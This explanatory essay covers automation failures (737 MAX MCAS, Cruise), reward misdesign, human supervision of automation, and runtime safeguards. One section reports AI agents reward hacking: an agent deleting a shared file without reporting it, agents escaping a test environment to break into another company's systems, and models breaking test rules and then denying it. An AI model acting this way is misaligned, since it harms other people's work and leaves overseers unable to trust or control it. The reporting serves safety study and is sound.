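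On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20° higher than the right one throughout the flight. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reports that the stabilizer pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each push with switches on their control wheels, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. They did not fully counter the last few pushes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59° higher than the right one, and that aircraft also crashed, killing 157 people.

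A faulty sensor reading started both 737 MAX accident sequences, but MCAS worked as designed. Boeing had accepted a design that one bad sensor could trigger because it expected pilots to correct the result. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed official guidance that assumed pilots would respond within three seconds.

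Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabilizer directly, which gave them one clear problem to diagnose. A real sensor fault also shook the captain's control column and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The Lion Air and Ethiopian crews faced several problems at once, and neither immediately began the procedure for a runaway stabilizer.

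The chance of an accident per flight is roughly

P(accident) = P(false reading) × P(pilots fail to correct it, given a false reading)

Suppose a false reading occurs once in 100,000 flights and pilots in the simulator fail to correct the stabilizer once in 10,000 attempts. Multiplying these rates gives one accident in a billion flights. If the extra alarms cause pilots to fail once in ten attempts, the accident rate rises a thousandfold, to one in a million flights. Boeing's tests left out the alarms, so they measured the wrong pilot failure rate.

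Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, two grades below "catastrophic", and this rating determined how strict the equipment requirements were. NTSB (2019) found that the assumptions behind the rating were consistent with the aviation regulator's rules and guidance, so Boeing could meet the official standard and still underestimate the danger. The NTSB therefore told the regulator that its guidance was inadequate.

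### Rewarding the wrong thing

The software in these four accidents followed rules that people had written. Engineers can instead train a controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high score, or reward. The reward serves as the goal specification, and the program may earn it in a way nobody intended.

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for moving towards the target but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general remedy the following year. A bonus does not change which behaviour is best if it has the form

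F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ gives each position a score, s and s′ are the positions before and after a step, and γ is how much the program discounts later rewards. With no discount (γ = 1), a bicycle that rides in a full circle ends where it started, and its bonuses add up to zero.

The remedy works for bonuses that guide learning, but the designer still has to decide how much the main outcomes are worth. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 50 for a crash. On a 10-kilometre trip that ends in a crash with probability p, its expected score is

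10 − 50p

Under this reward, a parked car scores 0 and driving scores higher whenever p, the probability of a crash, is below 20%. A car that crashes every 60 kilometres would therefore score higher than a parked one. Human drivers typically go hundreds of thousands of kilometres between serious collisions. The designer would have to raise the crash penalty to 500,000 points for a car to break even at one crash per 500,000 kilometres. But a car crashes often early in training, so a penalty that large may teach it to stay parked before it has learned to drive.

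Knox, Allievi and colleagues used this kind of calculation in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023). They devised eight checks for reward functions, such as whether a function ranks a successful trip above staying parked and staying parked above crashing. They applied the checks to published research on learned driving and found "near-universal flaws". The finding is good evidence that experts often write poor reward functions, but it covers only research projects and does not show how commercial driverless cars behave.

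Companies also use reinforcement learning to train AI agents, language models that carry out tasks on a computer. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a high score by a shortcut without doing the job properly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security startup Gray Swan, measures how often this happens in 20 models across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

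The rates differ greatly between models:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A range this wide suggests that agents can be capable without cheating often. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers cannot train their models on them. But the figures are averages over 25 chosen scenarios and may not match the rates in other work. If an agent cheated on 0.8% of real tasks and a company gave it 1,000 tasks a day, it would still cheat about eight times a day.

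The harm can also reach people outside the task. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents got out of a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity test.

### Limits on the means

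Designers can respond to all four problems by specifying what a machine must not do while pursuing its goal. Boeing's revision of MCAS consists largely of such limits. Air101 (2019) reports that the new version takes readings from both sensors and cannot operate if they differ by 5.5° or more. It can also activate only once unless the problem has completely cleared. Two readings are not enough to identify the faulty sensor, so MCAS stays inactive when they disagree. The pilots then fly without the function that Boeing added to improve the aircraft's handling, which is acceptable only if they can manage without it.

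Koopman proposes that after a collision, a driverless car should not move until it has located every pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath it. This rule would have kept the car still in the Cruise crash. But a car with no sensors facing the ground beneath it might never be able to confirm that nobody is there. It would then have to wait for a person to look, perhaps while blocking an ambulance. Koopman accepts a brief wait for remote assistance for the sake of safety, and that seems right for most collisions, given how badly a wrong guess can injure someone.

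A written limit needs some means of enforcement beyond the instruction itself. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of five models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that the models tried to break the rules in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the task. In one case, the institute had set up a task incorrectly, so no agent could complete it. The model kept trying and eventually ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems, which set off a security alert.

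People also cannot rely on asking a system afterwards whether it cheated. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked. A rule such as "do not use the internet" is much more effective if the computer has no internet connection.

### Ranked rules

Limits can conflict. For instance, a car may be unable to avoid a cyclist without crossing a solid line. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to handle such conflicts. Each rule scores every possible movement by how badly it would break that rule, and designers rank the rules by priority. The software compares two movements on the most important rule first and uses lower rules only to break ties. If "do not hit people" ranks above "do not cross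 a solid line", no number of crossed lines can outweigh a collision with the cyclist. Designers may also leave some rules unranked against each other.

A ranking is easier to inspect than a reward with dozens of numerical weights, but it doesn't correct false information. Cruise's software already gave priority to the collisions most likely to injure people. It chose the wrong response because it had assigned this collision to the wrong level.

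Ranked rules would have helped more if the software had kept track of its uncertainty. If it had estimated a 1-in-1,000 chance that someone was under the car, a strict ranking would have kept the car still, because any extra risk to a person outweighs any amount of blocked traffic. But the same ranking would keep every car parked, since driving always carries some risk to people. Designers therefore have to choose a level of risk that the software may ignore, which reintroduces the trade-off that the ranking was supposed to settle.

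### Searching for obstacles

Axel van Lamsweerde and Emmanuel Letier developed a way to look for false assumptions before an accident does. In *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000), they defined an obstacle, O, as a condition that could occur and would defeat a goal, G:

O, K ⊢ ¬G

Here K is the engineers' knowledge of the world, and ¬G means that the goal fails. Engineers start with ¬G and work backwards through K to find conditions that would cause it. They then estimate how likely and serious each obstacle is, and decide whether to prevent it, reduce its effects or change the goal.

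For the A320's spoilers, the search might go as follows:

1. The goal is that the spoilers extend when the aircraft is on the runway and the pilot has selected them.
2. The goal fails if the aircraft is on the runway, at least one shock absorber is not compressed, and the wheels on at least one side are turning slower than 72 knots.
3. A shock absorber may stay uncompressed if the aircraft lands fast, so that the wings still produce lift, or if it lands on one side first.
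4. A wheel may turn slowly if it is skimming over water or has not yet touched the runway firmly.
5. A fast, banked landing on a wet runway can therefore keep the spoilers locked.

This is close to what happened at Warsaw, although the search looks much easier in hindsight. Engineers can work backwards only through facts they have written down. They also have to consider combinations, because an accident may happen only when several unusual conditions occur at once. Fifty conditions form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, most of them harmless or impossible.

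A safety analysis can also miss hazards if it doesn't trace a failure back far enough. Boeing studied how pilots would respond to a moving stabilizer, regardless of what had moved it. If its engineers had traced the movement back to the faulty sensor, they would have had a reason to include the other warnings that the same fault produces.

People also have to take the results seriously. Koopman quotes Cruise staff who called it "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" to expect that the car should have tracked the pedestrian. An engineer who had raised the possibility of such a crash beforehand might have received the same answer. Estimating how likely an obstacle is helps a team set priorities, but it is also the step where the team can most easily dismiss a real danger.

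### Goals that people can revise

No search will find every obstacle, so people need to be able to correct a goal once the system is in use. Cruise's software recall was such a correction, but it came after the crash and could prevent only later ones.

Boeing was too slow to correct MCAS. It began work on a software update after the Lion Air crash but had not installed it 132 days later, when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed. Airlines flew the old version while the company worked to understand the problem and to write and test the change. Being able to revise a system's goal doesn't make the system safe before the revision is installed, unless someone also restricts or stops its use.

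Nguy (2026), in *Allostatic Control Systems*, examined this timing problem in a simulation. A fast program accepted or rejected cases by comparing their scores with a threshold, and a slower program moved the threshold if the results showed that it no longer suited the environment. One version of the slow program waited until it had enough completed results to justify a change. The other adjusted the threshold in the same way but without this requirement. The version that waited made decisions 1.51% more costly, mainly because its corrections often took effect after the environment had changed again.

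Nguy suggests a rough condition for such a system:

T_r ≤ T_m < T_e

T_m is the time needed to gather reliable evidence, T_r is the time the system takes to settle after the previous change, and T_e is how long the environment stays the same. Evidence gathered too soon may reflect only the previous correction, and evidence gathered too late describes past conditions. The experiment used artificial data, and a program rather than a person revised the goal, so the 1.51% figure does not apply to vehicles. The conflict between waiting for evidence and acting in time still applies to them, because people who revise goals also need evidence.

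During an accident, people may have no time to intervene. The Cruise car began moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, while its remote assistants took up to five seconds to connect. They could see and hear what was happening, but the car had started to pull over without waiting for them. People can correct a decision like that only if designers make the machine wait before it acts.

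### What procedures can do

Detailed procedures avoid some of these problems because people have worked out the steps in advance and can examine them one by one. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor fault. They worked through three checklists, including the one for a runaway stabilizer, and used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's motor. The captain tried reconnecting the motor, saw the problem return, and disconnected it again. The crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

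The checklist worked without the crew diagnosing the sensor or knowing about MCAS. They only had to recognise that the stabilizer was moving when it should not. A good procedure can give people a tested response when they don't have time to work one out themselves.

Cruise had written a plan for responding to serious crashes, and its staff might have benefited from following it, but they abandoned it as "too manually intensive". Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise contacted emergency services, and it was a bystander who called them.

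A procedure can also fail when people follow it in conditions that its designers did not foresee. The Ethiopian crew used the same cutout switches as the earlier Lion Air crew, but MCAS had already pushed the nose down and they had not fully reversed this. The switches stopped MCAS but also disconnected the electric controls that could have corrected the stabilizer quickly. The crew then had to turn a wheel by hand, which the first officer tried and found did not work, according to Ethiopia's preliminary accident report. About half a minute before the crash, the electric controls were working again, which suggests that the crew had reconnected the motor. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

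The pilots at Warsaw also followed an instruction that made their situation worse. Lufthansa's manual allowed them to add up to 20 knots when they expected windshear, as protection against a sudden loss of airspeed. They did so, but the wind was now behind them, which raised their ground speed further. They touched down at about 170 knots over the ground instead of the usual 130 or so in still air. Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, the brakes and other stopping forces had to remove about 1.7 times as much energy.

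The manual permitted the extra speed only if the runway was long enough, but Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw points out that the manual's landing tables gave no way to calculate the landing distance at that speed. The crew also ignored other parts of the windshear instructions, including a warning about tailwinds, so they were not simply following a bad procedure. Abandoning the landing, also a standard procedure, would have worked, but the pilots first had to recognise that the landing was going wrong.

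## Are people good backups when automation fails?

Many automated systems rely on a person to take over when something goes wrong, as Boeing relied on pilots to correct MCAS. The person may have done nothing but watch for hours or years before then. Researchers have used laboratories, nuclear simulators and cars to study how well people take over, and their results are more mixed than the best-known argument on the subject suggests.

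### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, set out that argument in five pages. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was mainly concerned with industrial plants. She observed that a designer who distrusts operators and tries to eliminate them still leaves them the tasks that the designer can't work out how to automate. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The designer automates the predictable tasks. The operator has to watch the automation and deal with whatever it can't handle.
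2. The operator now seldom controls the plant by hand, so their skill declines.
3. The operator also loses track of what the plant is doing, because people build up that knowledge by controlling it.
4. When the automation fails, something is probably wrong with the plant as well, so controlling it takes more skill than usual.
5. The operator therefore has to do the hardest part of the job with little practice and little information.

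Bainbridge cited studies of operators who moved a plant from one setting to another. Experienced operators made few adjustments, and the plant moved smoothly to its new level. Inexperienced operators overshot, corrected, and overshot again. An expert who has spent years only watching a screen may behave like a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether a fault or their own corrections are making the plant swing.

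Third, even a skilled person may struggle when they have to take over in seconds, because they have no time to get a feel for what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this.

Vigilance experiments have shown that even motivated people can keep effective attention on a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. Designers can add an alarm, but somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make operators write down readings every hour, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a computer decides faster than a person can, using more information, nobody can check its decisions in real time.

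Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

The paper draws on other people's research and does not measure how often operators fail. But its third step makes the testable prediction that people who have been watching a task will recover from a failure more slowly than people who have been doing it.

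### Experiments on being "out of the loop"

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this prediction in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or choose an option. Some participants made every decision themselves, some left every decision to the program, and others shared the work with it in various ways. The program then failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

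Participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next. It was lower under automation and varied greatly with how much control a participant had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers. The experiment was too short for participants to lose skills built up over years, so the result supports Bainbridge's third step but is little evidence for or against the second.

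In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked automation as greater if it did more of a given stage of the work or extended to later stages. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and each outcome. A correlation of +1 means that the outcome always rose with the degree of automation, −1 that it always fell, and 0 that there was no consistent pattern.

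| Outcome | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | −0.24 |

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder (*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*).

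The results behind the −0.34 vary widely. Only nine of the experiments measured how people coped after a complete breakdown. More automation made people cope worse in five of these, had almost no relationship with how they coped in three, and made them cope better in one. The trade-off looked much steeper when automation chose actions as well as analysing information, with a correlation of −0.90 for performance after a failure, but that figure averages just two experiments. The method ranked results by whether they were statistically significant and ignored their size, so a designer can't use it to estimate how many seconds of delay to expect. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

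### The nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same trade-off among professionals, who have career experience that students lack. They analysed an experiment in which licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant carried out procedures on paper or with three degrees of computer help. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling faults, and their situation awareness rose, although the trade-off predicts that it should fall.

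*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes three more simulator studies. In one from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. Experts reviewed the records and identified 17 occasions when a crew had probably lost track of events, but performance did not decline as expected. In another study, the researchers tried to calculate how automated each of six realistic scenarios was, and found that they could produce almost any ranking by changing what they counted. If "degree of automation" has no stable meaning in a real control room, designers can't predict much from correlations with it.

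Wickens and colleagues raised several objections to the experiment with licensed crews:

- Only eight crews took part, which may be too few to reveal a difference.
- The faults were in the plant's valves. The computerised procedures kept working throughout, so the experiment never tested what happens when the automation itself fails.
- The test of situation awareness asked crews which readings were important, and a crew can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
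- The operators' own ratings did follow the predicted pattern, with more trouble staying "in the loop" at higher degrees of automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered these points in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

The objection about the valves is the most serious for judging people as backups, because a working computer procedure could well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. The small sample also matters, since a simple comparison of two conditions across eight crews would reliably detect only a difference larger than about one standard deviation. The experiment shows that results from students may not apply unchanged to professionals, but it doesn't show that professionals are immune to the problem.

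It may not contradict Bainbridge either. She predicted trouble for operators who lack practice, but nuclear crews practise emergencies in simulators and work in teams.

### How quickly drivers take over

Most drivers have never practised taking over from a car. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. Each time ran from the alert or hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

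Drivers' reported average times to take over from the automation range from 0.87 seconds, when they had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign, to 19.8 seconds, when the car gave them a 60-second countdown. An earlier review of 25 studies found that drivers typically took about 3 seconds. A car on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 90 metres in 3 seconds.

Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when the alert used sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They responded more slowly when holding a device or looking away from the road. Age had no consistent effect. Drivers who have more time tend to use it, so the 19.8-second average does not mean that people need 20 seconds. Zhang and colleagues therefore want researchers to separate how fast drivers can take over from how fast they choose to.

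A designer has to allow for slow drivers as well as average ones. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that some individuals may have taken much longer than the averages suggest, and that collisions come from these outliers. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which has the long right tail common in reaction times, with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. With 7 seconds' notice, about 2% of drivers would then take over too late.

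Reviewers have disagreed about how much notice a driver needs to take over. One judged less than 7 seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and another considered 10 seconds adequate. At motorway speed, a car travels about 300 metres in 10 seconds. It can give that much notice before a mapped motorway ends, but not before a sensor suddenly fails.

The studies may also overstate how well drivers take over. Almost all took place in simulators, where people expect something to happen, while an ordinary driver's first takeover may come after months of uneventful trips. Takeover time also doesn't measure how well people drive afterwards, so a driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into the next lane is still recorded as having a good takeover time.

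At Level 2, the driver may get no alert and has to notice the failure by watching the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, 19 of them on real roads, with 1,482 participants in total. Drivers using partial automation were more likely than people driving by hand to look away from the road and to do other things, such as texting, but the two groups' mental workload did not differ significantly.

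### Four emergencies

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path. Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking whenever the car drove itself and relied on the operator to intervene, but she was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the crash. US investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the staff in each test car from two people to one.

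On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew were awake and trying to control the aircraft, but the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, meaning they no longer produced enough lift. Although the speed readings recovered within about a minute, the crew never recognised the stall, and all 228 people on board died. The two co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The stall warning also misled the crew because it stopped when the measured speed dropped below 60 knots and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

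People can also turn a fault that the automation is handling into an accident. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve was closed because a light on their panel had gone out, but this showed only that the valve had received an electrical signal to close. Emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the lost water. The operators thought the system held too much water, so they cut the flow, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

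Qantas flight 72, on another Airbus A330, is a case where the human backup worked. On 7 October 2008, while the aircraft was cruising off Western Australia, a faulty unit sent false angle-of-attack readings to the flight computers, which twice pushed the nose down. The first dive threw people against the ceiling, and 119 people were hurt in total. The captain countered the dives, flew by hand amid a stream of false warnings, and landed at a remote airfield. He did not have to identify the faulty unit to do this, he had 37,000 feet of height to work with, and each false command was brief.

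Four emergencies can't show how often people succeed. Investigators write long reports when people fail to prevent an accident, but a driver who brakes in time for something the car missed usually leaves no record.

### When does supervision help?

A simple model shows what those missing records would have to contain. Suppose that automation makes dangerous failures at a rate f, that people catch a share c of them, and that people cause accidents of their own at a rate h, as the operators did at Three Mile Island. If every uncaught failure leads to an accident, then

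accident rate with supervision = f(1 − c) + h

accident rate without supervision = f

Supervision therefore reduces accidents only when

f × c > h

Two invented systems show how better automation can make things worse. For simplicity, h is zero in both.

| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures | 1 in 1,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 hours |
| Share that people catch | 99% | 80% |
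| Accidents with supervision | 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 in 50,000 hours |
| Accidents without supervision | 1 in 1,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 hours |

The newer system fails a tenth as often but has twice as many accidents, because people miss 20% of its failures instead of 1%. In general, making a system more reliable causes more accidents if the share of failures that people miss grows by a larger factor than the number of failures shrinks. In this case, people would have to catch at least 90% of the newer system's failures for it to be as safe as the older one.

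But people can be much worse backups than the designer hoped and still be worth having. The inattentive supervisor of the newer system prevents four out of five accidents, so removing that person would make accidents five times as frequent.

Human supervision can do more harm than good when failures are very rare. If a system fails once in 10 million hours and people catch 80% of the failures, they prevent one accident every 12.5 million hours. A supervisor who caused one accident every million hours would cause 12.5 accidents for each one prevented.

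The model's hardest input to measure is c. Bainbridge argued that people stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked well for a long time, which would make c fall as f falls. The finding that drivers respond faster after a recent takeover fits this argument. The 2014 meta-analysis supports it less directly, because it compared how much the automation did, not how rarely it failed. None of this evidence shows that c would fall from 99% to 80%. The share also depends on the kind of failure, since people have a better chance of responding in time to a slow leak than to a car that swerves.

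The model also treats f as fixed. A designer who can't count on a person has a reason to build a better fallback, which would lower f. A company that expects its operators to catch mistakes may accept weaker software, as Uber did when it disabled emergency braking.

### One person and several machines

Companies can save money by having one person watch several machines, but this divides the person's attention. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents an interface for supervising drone fleets, describes a measure called fan-out that estimates how many machines one person can handle. In its simplest form it is

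fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is how long a drone can work usefully after it gets instructions, and interaction time is how long it takes to instruct it. If a drone can work for 60 seconds and each instruction takes 10, one person can keep six drones busy. This number, called the fan-out, is an upper limit for routine work and leaves the person no time to handle emergencies.

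Emergencies may also coincide. Suppose one person looks after 20 vehicles, and each needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. When one vehicle asks for help, the chance that at least one of the other 19 already needs it is

1 − 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 17%

About one request in six may have to wait for an operator. The real figure could be much higher, because a storm or a network fault can stop many vehicles at once. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) examines how one remote operator handles parallel requests from automated vehicles at road works, and cites earlier research on how many extra operators a fleet needs while one operator is fully occupied with a single vehicle. Switching between vehicles also takes time, because the operator has to work out each new situation from the beginning.

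A better interface can help. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked people to monitor autonomous ground and aerial vehicles for hazards. Participants who got touch cues, alone or with visual cues, reported better situation awareness than those who got only visual cues, and no higher workload. These scores came from a questionnaire, so they reflect how aware people felt but don't measure how many hazards they would have caught.

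### Three responses

People who accept most of this evidence draw different conclusions from it. Some would remove the person, because if people can't respond in time, a designer who relies on them has no real backup. Bainbridge agreed for failures that unfold within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors. She wanted a reliable automatic response to these "whatever the investment needed", and thought that if engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. But removing the person doesn't provide that response. Removing the operator from the Uber car, for example, would have left its software unchanged.

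Other researchers would keep people more involved. Endsley and Kiris found that people coped better with a failure if they had kept some control. Endsley and David Kaber tested a wider range of automation levels in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), and found that people recovered less well from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the actions for them. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in every shift. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues against treating human variability as a defect to control, because procedures and automation work only because people adapt them to circumstances.

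Giving people more hands-on work has a drawback, because automation usually does the routine work better. If more hands-on work raised the share of failures that people catch in the model's newer system from 80% to 95%, accidents from missed failures would drop from 2 to 0.5 per 100,000 hours. The change would be worthwhile only if the extra hands-on work caused fewer than 1.5 accidents per 100,000 hours. An airline can estimate that number from its flight records more easily than a carmaker can for millions of different drivers.

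A third group would improve the displays and the training. At Three Mile Island, a light that showed the valve's actual position would have given the operators the information they lacked. In *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, Wickens (2021) reports benefits from making an imperfect air traffic control aid more transparent to its users. Bainbridge wanted automation to "fail obviously", because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is too large to control. Cruise control, for example, can hide a weak engine by opening the throttle further. A designer could have the system warn the driver whenever it is working unusually hard.

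After Three Mile Island, American regulators put more emphasis on training. *Novices as models of expert operators* recounts how they came to require nuclear plants to have simulators for testing and retraining operators. But nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of a fixed response to each fault. She found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then kept them in the system to provide intelligence.

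The three responses suit different situations, and Bainbridge chose between them largely by how much time there is:

| Situation | Bainbridge's recommendation |
|---|---|
| Stopping is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically |
| Harm follows within seconds | Respond automatically, or don't build the system if failure would be unacceptable |
| There is a little more time | Have people use responses they have practised intensively, with automatic help if there are too many steps |
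| The process can wait several minutes | Let a person work out what is wrong and act |

A Level 3 car that gives its driver several seconds' notice to take over belongs in the third row. Bainbridge called for frequent practice on a realistic simulator in that case. Airline pilots and nuclear operators get such practice, but ordinary drivers do not.

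## Can an automatic safeguard replace the human supervisor?

A driver who has never practised handling an emergency is a weak backup. Engineers can instead guard a machine with a second machine, which doesn't get bored and can respond within a fraction of a second. Nuclear reactors, fighter jets and some small aircraft already have such safeguards.

### Guarding a complex controller with a simple one

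The more capable a controller is, the harder it is to prove safe. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha suggested that engineers could use such a controller without that proof if a simpler system could take over when needed. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes this as a way to combine two algorithms to get the features of one and the safety of the other.

The design, called Simplex, has four parts:

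- The complex controller does the work. Nobody has to prove that it is safe.
- The backup controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify.
- The monitor checks whether the plant is close to a state from which the backup could no longer save it.
- The switching rule determines when the backup takes control and when it hands control back.

Engineers use the broader term runtime assurance for any simple, trusted monitor that overrides a complex controller when a safety limit is near.

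Sha (2008) explains the principle with the example of sorting a list. A fast but unproven program sorts the list, and a short check tests whether the items are in order. If they aren't, the system sorts the list again with bubble sort, which is slow but proven correct. For a million items, the check takes 999,999 comparisons, a good fast program needs about 20 million, and bubble sort may need 500 billion. The combined system may be slow, but it always returns a correctly sorted list. Sha points out that this is true even if the unproven component is a human.

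However, the check has to cover everything that matters. A program that returned "1, 2, 3" for every list would pass a test that only checks order, so the system also has to stop the fast program from adding, deleting or changing items.

A team could instead write several versions of the complex program and use the majority output. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper, reports that splitting a budget this way can raise or lower reliability. Suppose a program's failure rate is proportional to its complexity and inversely proportional to the effort spent on it. One version built with the whole budget completes a mission 90% of the time (e^−0.1). If the team splits the budget equally among three versions, each works 74% of the time (e^−0.3), and at least two work only 83% of the time, even if they fail independently. If the team instead spends half the budget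 on a core with a tenth of the complex program's complexity, the core works 98% of the time (e^−0.02). The complex program gets less effort and fails more often, but safety depends on the core.

### Braking in time

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow it by 6 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

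d = vt + v²/(2b) = 15 × 0.2 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 3 + 18.75 = 21.75 metres

where v is the speed, t the delay and b the braking rate. The monitor must therefore act by the time the obstacle is 21.75 metres away.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as

u_act = u_des if the predicted next state is safe, and u_b otherwise

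where u_des is the complex controller's command, u_b is the backup's, and u_act is the one that reaches the plant. The rule looks one step ahead because the monitor checks only at intervals. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, the car covers 1.5 metres between checks. At 23 metres the car could still stop, but by the next check it would be 21.5 metres away and could not, so the monitor has to brake now.

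At greater distances, the rule leaves the route, the lane and the speed to the complex controller. It doesn't ensure that the car reaches its destination, since a parked car passes every check.

On a wet road the brakes might manage only 3 m/s², and the car would need 3 + 37.5 = 40.5 metres to stop. A monitor that assumes a dry road would still wait to brake until the obstacle was 21.75 metres away, and the car would hit it at about 10.6 metres per second (38 km/h). Like the A320's software at Warsaw, the monitor would have done what its designer specified, but on a false assumption.

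The designer could assume that the road is always wet, but the car would then brake almost twice as early as necessary on dry days. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains more generally that switching conditions worked out in advance need little computing time, but are only as reliable as the calculations behind them and can make the system overcautious. Other designs prove safety while the system runs, but a fast vehicle may not have enough time for the computation.

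### Control barrier functions

The Simplex monitor does nothing at 23.3 metres and brakes fully at 23.2. As *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes, other safeguards intervene gradually. Many of them use a control barrier function, a formula h(x) that measures how far the state x is from danger. It is positive when the system is safe, zero at the edge and negative beyond it, so the safe set is every state where

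h(x) ≥ 0

For the car on a dry road, with the brake delay left out for simplicity, h = d − v²/12. This is the distance to the obstacle minus the distance needed to stop. The safeguard permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the designer picks. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge, where h is zero, it may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, h never drops below its starting value times e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative.

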